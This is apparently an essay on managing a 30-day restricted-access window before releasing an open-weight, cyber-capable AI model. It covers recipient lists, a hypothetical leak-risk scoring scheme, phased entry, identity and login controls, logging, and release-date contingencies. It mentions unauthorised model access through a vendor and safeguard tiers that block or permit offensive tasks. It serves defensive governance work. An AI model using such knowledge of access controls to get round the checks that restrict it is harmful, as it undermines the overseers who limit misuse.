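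The developer could extend the ban for 30 days after release to give excluded vendors time to catch up. That seems fair for a hosting service, but for security products it would do more harm than good, because customers would have to wait for protection just as attackers got the model.

Releasing findings to everyone affected at the same time helps ordinary companies most. If a recipient finds a flaw in a component that 20 companies build into their products, all 20 should hear about it together, including the recipient's competitors. Security vendors outside the list should get the details they need to write blocking rules at the same time as vendors on it, under the same secrecy terms. Anthropic promised a public report on Glasswing within 90 days, which would be far too late for this purpose. Shared findings still wouldn't help an excluded bank with code that only it uses.

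A fixed end date limits all three complaints, and an open-weight developer can set one more credibly than a closed developer can, because publication ends the exclusivity for good. The date needs some flexibility in case testing reveals a new danger or a critical fix isn't ready. The developer should state the permitted reasons for delay in advance and decide on any delay without giving recipients a vote, because they might profit from a longer window.

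Companies that receive the weights early can keep their lead after the public release. When DeepSeek published V4-Pro on April 24, 2026, under a license that lets anyone use and sell it, Nvidia and AMD could start tuning their software, but Huawei had already done weeks of work. The chip analyst Ben Bajarin told Reuters that the effect on the US companies was minimal and that AI coding tools had cut such work "from months to weeks". Excluded security vendors might also catch up technically within weeks, but a recipient that signs customers to three-year contracts on release day will keep those customers much longer. The developer can shorten the technical lead by publishing its setup instructions and the recipients' testing methods with the weights, so that excluded companies don't have to work them out themselves.

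## Drawing up the list and running the window

In this hypothetical example, a developer plans to publish an open-weight model at the end of day 30. No attacker will have an equally capable model before then unless something leaks. Every recipient uses the model through hosted access, so the weights stay with the developer. The list sizes, leak chances, scores and dates are also assumptions.

The developer has no official method to follow, because Executive Order 14409 gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners and the government has not published its framework.

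### Three possible lists

All three lists include the same 20 core recipients: 12 makers of software and control equipment, two security firms that work for open-source projects, four other security firms and two government cyber-defense teams. The lists differ in how they treat 200 small operators, such as water utilities and rural hospitals. List A excludes them, List B gives each one a login, and List C instead admits two hosting providers that run the model for them.

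A score represents the harm a recipient's work prevents in a day. Each core recipient gets 10 points a day. An operator with its own login gets 0.2, because it can correct its settings but can't repair its suppliers' products. Each provider serves 100 operators and gets 15 points, or 0.15 per operator. This assumes a provider does slightly worse than the operator itself would, which favors List B.

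| | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 20 core | 20 core, 200 operators | 20 core, 2 providers |
| Assumed leak chance over 30 days | 0.5% each | 0.5% per core recipient, 2% per operator | 0.5% per core recipient, 1% per provider |
| Chance of any leak | 9.5% | 98% | 11% |
| Expected head start | 28.5 days | 7.1 days | 28.3 days |
| Assumed points per day | 200 | 240 | 230 |
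| Expected total points | 5,710 | 1,710 | 6,500 |

The leak chances and head starts come from the earlier formulas for independent recipients. The total is the head start multiplied by the points per day.

Giving operators their own logins adds 40 points a day but shortens everyone's expected head start by about 21 days. The two providers deliver three-quarters of the same benefit and shorten it by only about seven hours. On these assumptions, the developer should choose List C.

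### The rule for admitting one more recipient

The same comparison works for a single candidate. Let S be the current list's points per day and T its expected head start. A candidate that scores s points a day shortens the head start to T′. The developer should admit it if

s × T′ > S × (T − T′)

The left side is the protection the candidate adds, and the right side is the protection everyone else loses because the head start is shorter.

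Adding one small operator to List A would shorten the list's head start by 0.28 days. The core recipients would lose 56 points and the operator would add fewer than 6, so the operator stays off the list. Adding a provider with a 1% chance of leaking would take 28 points from the others and add 426.

As a quicker approximation for a short list, a candidate's share of the list's points should be more than half its leak chance. An operator with a 2% leak chance would need more than 2 points a day, which is 1% of List A's 200 points and ten times the operator's assumed score.

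The rule can give the wrong answer if the list is already bad. On List B, another operator would need only about 1.1 points a day, because the 200 operators on it have already used up most of the head start. The developer should therefore start with an empty list and add candidates in order of points per percentage point of leak chance. Core recipients score 20 on that measure, providers 15 and operators 0.1.

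### When the choice changes

Nobody knows the true leak rates or scores, so the developer should check how much its estimates would have to change before another list did better.

| Changed assumption | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,710 | 1,710 | 6,500 |
| Operators are as careful as core recipients (0.5%) | 5,710 | 4,360 | 6,500 |
| Every leak chance is five times higher | 4,710 | 330 | 5,170 |
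| Only one leak in ten ends the head start | 5,970 | 5,900 | 6,860 |
| Each provider has a 15% leak chance | 5,710 | 1,710 | 5,620 |
| Each operator's own work is worth 4 points a day | 5,710 | 7,130 | 6,500 |

The one-in-ten case is fairer to List B, because a stolen login seldom ends the head start for everyone. Even then, List B does slightly worse than List A.

List C beats List A until each provider's leak chance reaches about 14%. List B would beat List A only if each operator's leak chance fell below 0.2%, which is lower than a core recipient's, or if each operator's work were worth more than 3 points a day. A large grid company with its own security team might do work worth that much, but it should apply as a core recipient. The last row also assumes that providers can't do any of the operators' extra work. If they could do three-quarters of it, List C would be best again.

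### Who enters on which day

The leak formula gives no reason to delay a ready recipient. If the two providers started ten days late, the core recipients would gain about 31 points from the lower risk, but the providers' work would fall by about 290 points. Admitting recipients in waves makes sense only if some need others' results first, or if the developer needs a few days to test its controls.

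The order in which defenders start depends largely on repair times. If confirming and fixing a flaw takes three weeks, as assumed earlier, a flaw found after day 9 won't have a fix by day 30, and customers will still need time to install the fix. Companies that make products for other people should therefore start first.

| Day | Who enters | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before day 1 | Nobody | The developer finishes its danger tests, checks candidates and lets them practice with a published model |
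| 1 | 12 makers and the two firms working for open-source projects | Their fixes take longest to reach users |
| 4 | Four security firms and two government teams | The developer has tested its logs and shutoff controls on real users, and the first suspected flaws are ready to check |
| 8 | Two hosting providers | They have spent the first week listing operators' systems, which doesn't require the model |
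| 15 onward | Nobody new gets the model | Operators, sharing centers and excluded vendors receive tested fixes and blocking rules as these become ready |
| 30 | Everyone | The developer publishes the weights |

By the same scores, this schedule is worth 6,160 points, about 5% less than admitting all of List C on day 1. The actual loss is probably smaller, since a provider has few fixes to install in the first week. In return, a mistake in the access controls exposes the model to 14 organizations instead of 22.

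From about day 10, recipients should spend less time searching and more time finishing repairs. Companies that run their own software, such as cloud providers, can keep searching because they can install a late fix themselves.

Project Glasswing also grew in waves, but it had no publication date to meet, and most hardware companies joined in the second wave, eight weeks in. A 30-day window would close before then, so equipment makers have to be in the first wave.

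Anthropic also offered trusted security teams the tools it had built to help partners search faster. An open-weight developer should hand out its own on day 1, or each recipient will spend part of the month building them. The developer should also pay for the open-source work. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic promised $35 million in credits, partly for organizations that patch open-source projects.

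### Operating rules

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which covers hosted closed models, is the most detailed public template for these rules. Its rules fit the hosted stage of an open-weight release but include no way to control a copy of the weights.

Identity checks should cover both the organization and the person applying. Anthropic asks for a company's legal name, address and registration number, and it prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry. It aims to answer applications within two days for its basic tier and within two weeks for its authorized attack testing tier, though high demand has slowed the second. Two weeks is nearly half of the hypothetical window, so the developer has to finish these checks before day 1.

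The developer should also match each recipient's permissions to its job. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of 50 tasks on Opus 5.5. The basic tier's safeguards blocked 46 of them. The attack-testing tier's safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. A provider that only checks settings doesn't need the attack-testing tier.

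The list should name every user, and each user should have a separate login. Anthropic limits its attack-testing tier to 75 people per organization and its most permissive tier to 25. In both tiers, an administrator can add only members of the team named in the application. If an organization using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the limit, all the organization's workspaces lose access until it removes the extra people. Using the earlier figure of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak per person, a limit of 50 users gives the 0.5% chance assumed for core recipients, and a limit of 100 gives the 1% assumed for providers.

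Logins also need protection against theft. For both of these tiers, Anthropic requires background checks, company-controlled devices and a second login step that resists phishing. It is also replacing long-lived access keys, which a thief could use for months. An open-weight developer could make every credential expire within a day and end access as soon as a recipient finishes the agreed work.

Logs should record who used the model, when, how much and on which product. The developer also needs to see requests and answers when something looks wrong, but these contain recipients' code and details of unfixed flaws. The developer should store these records separately, let only a few named employees open them and delete them on a date set in advance. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain data, with exceptions for some organizations. It also places restrictions on access through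 Amazon's Bedrock service, which doesn't yet support human review of automated warnings.

Contractors should not get access through someone else's account. If a company relies on outside testers, Anthropic tells the testing firm to submit its own application. The developer's own vendors need the same limits, since the outsiders who used Mythos reportedly gained access through one of Anthropic's vendors.

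A hosting provider works for many customers, so it needs an extra rule. Under Anthropic's terms for managed services, a provider's staff may use the model for customers, but customers may not send it requests or see its raw answers. They receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. With that rule, List C's 200 operators can get help without 200 more sets of logins.

Recipients should report a flaw to the product's maker within two days of confirming it, because waiting makes duplicate reports more likely. VulnCheck found that the number of entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September 8 and November 2, 2026, although some of that increase may reflect a bulk update. One coordinator for each product can merge duplicates and keep the details of each flaw in an encrypted store.

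Many flaws will still be within the usual 90 days of secrecy when the weights are released, and the developer shouldn't publish their details on day 30 just because the window has closed. It should tell each maker the release date at the start. By day 28, it should also send blocking rules to security vendors, whether or not they are on the list.

The developer can keep its recipients' findings secret now and still prove later what they were. For example, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details, for each listed finding. Anyone who later sees the details can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody changed them. This check would not catch a recipient that secretly kept a flaw off the list.

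The developer must be able to withdraw access from one person, one organization or everyone. It should practice all three before day 1, because it may get very little warning, as Anthropic did with the export directive in June.

If the developer suspects misuse, it should suspend the login immediately and investigate within a day. The recipient should then be able to appeal through the same quick process that rejected candidates use. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A developer choosing which of several competing firms get access should write down more specific reasons for withdrawing it.

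### When something goes wrong

The developer should decide before day 1 what would change the release date, because recipients and excluded companies will each press for the date that suits them. It can release the model early, keep the date, postpone release to a new fixed date, or postpone it indefinitely.

| Trouble | Decision | Immediate action |
|---|---|---|
| Someone posts the weights publicly | Publish early, within a day | Send out all available fixes and blocking rules |
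| Someone uses a stolen login | Keep day 30 | Cancel the login and check what the intruder found |
| A list of unfixed flaws leaks | Keep day 30 | Release fixes or temporary blocks for those flaws |
| A rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model | Publish early, after a two-day test confirms that the models are equal | Send out all available fixes and blocking rules |
| Tests show that the model is more dangerous than expected | Hold | Suspend access and test again |
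| A recipient finds one flaw that could harm millions of people | Extend once, by up to 14 days, if a fix can reach most users in that time | Put more people on the fix and prepare a temporary block |
| Ordinary fixes are unfinished on day 30 | Publish on time | Send affected users temporary protections |

After a public leak, attackers have the model and excluded defenders don't, so waiting only hurts the defenders. But if one government quietly steals the model, publishing early would give it to every other attacker as well, so the developer should keep the planned release date and speed up the most important repairs.

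A rival's closed model with effective safeguards doesn't justify early publication, because most attackers still can't use it fully. The two-day test guards against a rival exaggerating its model's abilities.

The developer can withhold the model from release only while the weights are secret, which is another reason to give recipients hosted access. It should withhold the model if it turns out to pose a serious danger outside cybersecurity, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because patching software wouldn't reduce that danger.

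Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, of the kind that might justify an extension. Anthropic reported that the model had built an attack that could forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have used it to run a convincing copy of a bank's website. If a recipient found such a flaw on day 26 and the fix took the usual three weeks, the fix would be ready on day 47, after even a 14-day extension had ended. The software's maker would have to work faster than usual, or the developer would have to rely on a temporary block.

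For List C, a 14-day extension adds about a 5% chance of a leak. It also makes every excluded defender wait and gives rivals two more weeks to catch up. The developer should therefore allow only one extension.

Unfinished ordinary fixes aren't a good enough reason to extend the window. Glasswing's patch counts suggest that there will almost always be some, so a window extended for them might never close.

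### Judging the window afterward

The main measure of success should be how many serious flaws defenders fixed on the affected systems before the weights came out. Counting the flaws found is easier, but it is a much weaker measure of safety.

The Hacker News reported Anthropic's claim that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. Anthropic had survey data from only some partners and thought the true impact was at least five times higher. Neither figure measures how many systems became safer.

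Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable guide to impact than the number of confirmed flaws, but warns that users may not have installed the patches widely. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes a project that emphasizes fixes, but its 400 fixes protect only the customers who install them.

The invented developer might end day 30 with these results, all assumed:

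| Result on day 30 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 400 |
| Fix released | 150 |
| Fix installed on at least half of affected systems | 60 |
| Installed, and missed by the best published model | 35 |

The last row comes closest to measuring what early access added. To calculate it, the developer runs the best published model on the original code and excludes every flaw that model also finds, since defenders could have found those without early access. The developer should also report how many systems each fix reached, because one fix may protect a billion phones and another a hundred pumps.

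Makers of software that updates itself can count installations directly. Hosting providers can report them for their operators. For open-source components buried in other products, the developer will have to survey a sample of users. It should repeat all the counts 30 and 90 days after release, because many fixes will arrive late.

Some other results would help the developer run a better window next time:

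- how many leaks it detected and how long it took to cut off access
- how many hours maintainers spent on false alarms and duplicates
- how many fixes broke something or created a new flaw
- how many of the flaws found in the window attackers later used, and whether a fix was available at the time

If recipients use the model to write patches, they should take particular care to catch faulty ones. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks. A person who knows the product should review each patch, even if that means finishing fewer by day 30.

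The developer should also compare the fixes each group installed with the score it assumed for that group. If the providers' 200 operators installed almost nothing, 15 points a day was too high, and the next list should give the providers' places to equipment makers. If a few operators fixed serious problems that no provider would have noticed, those operators should get their own logins.
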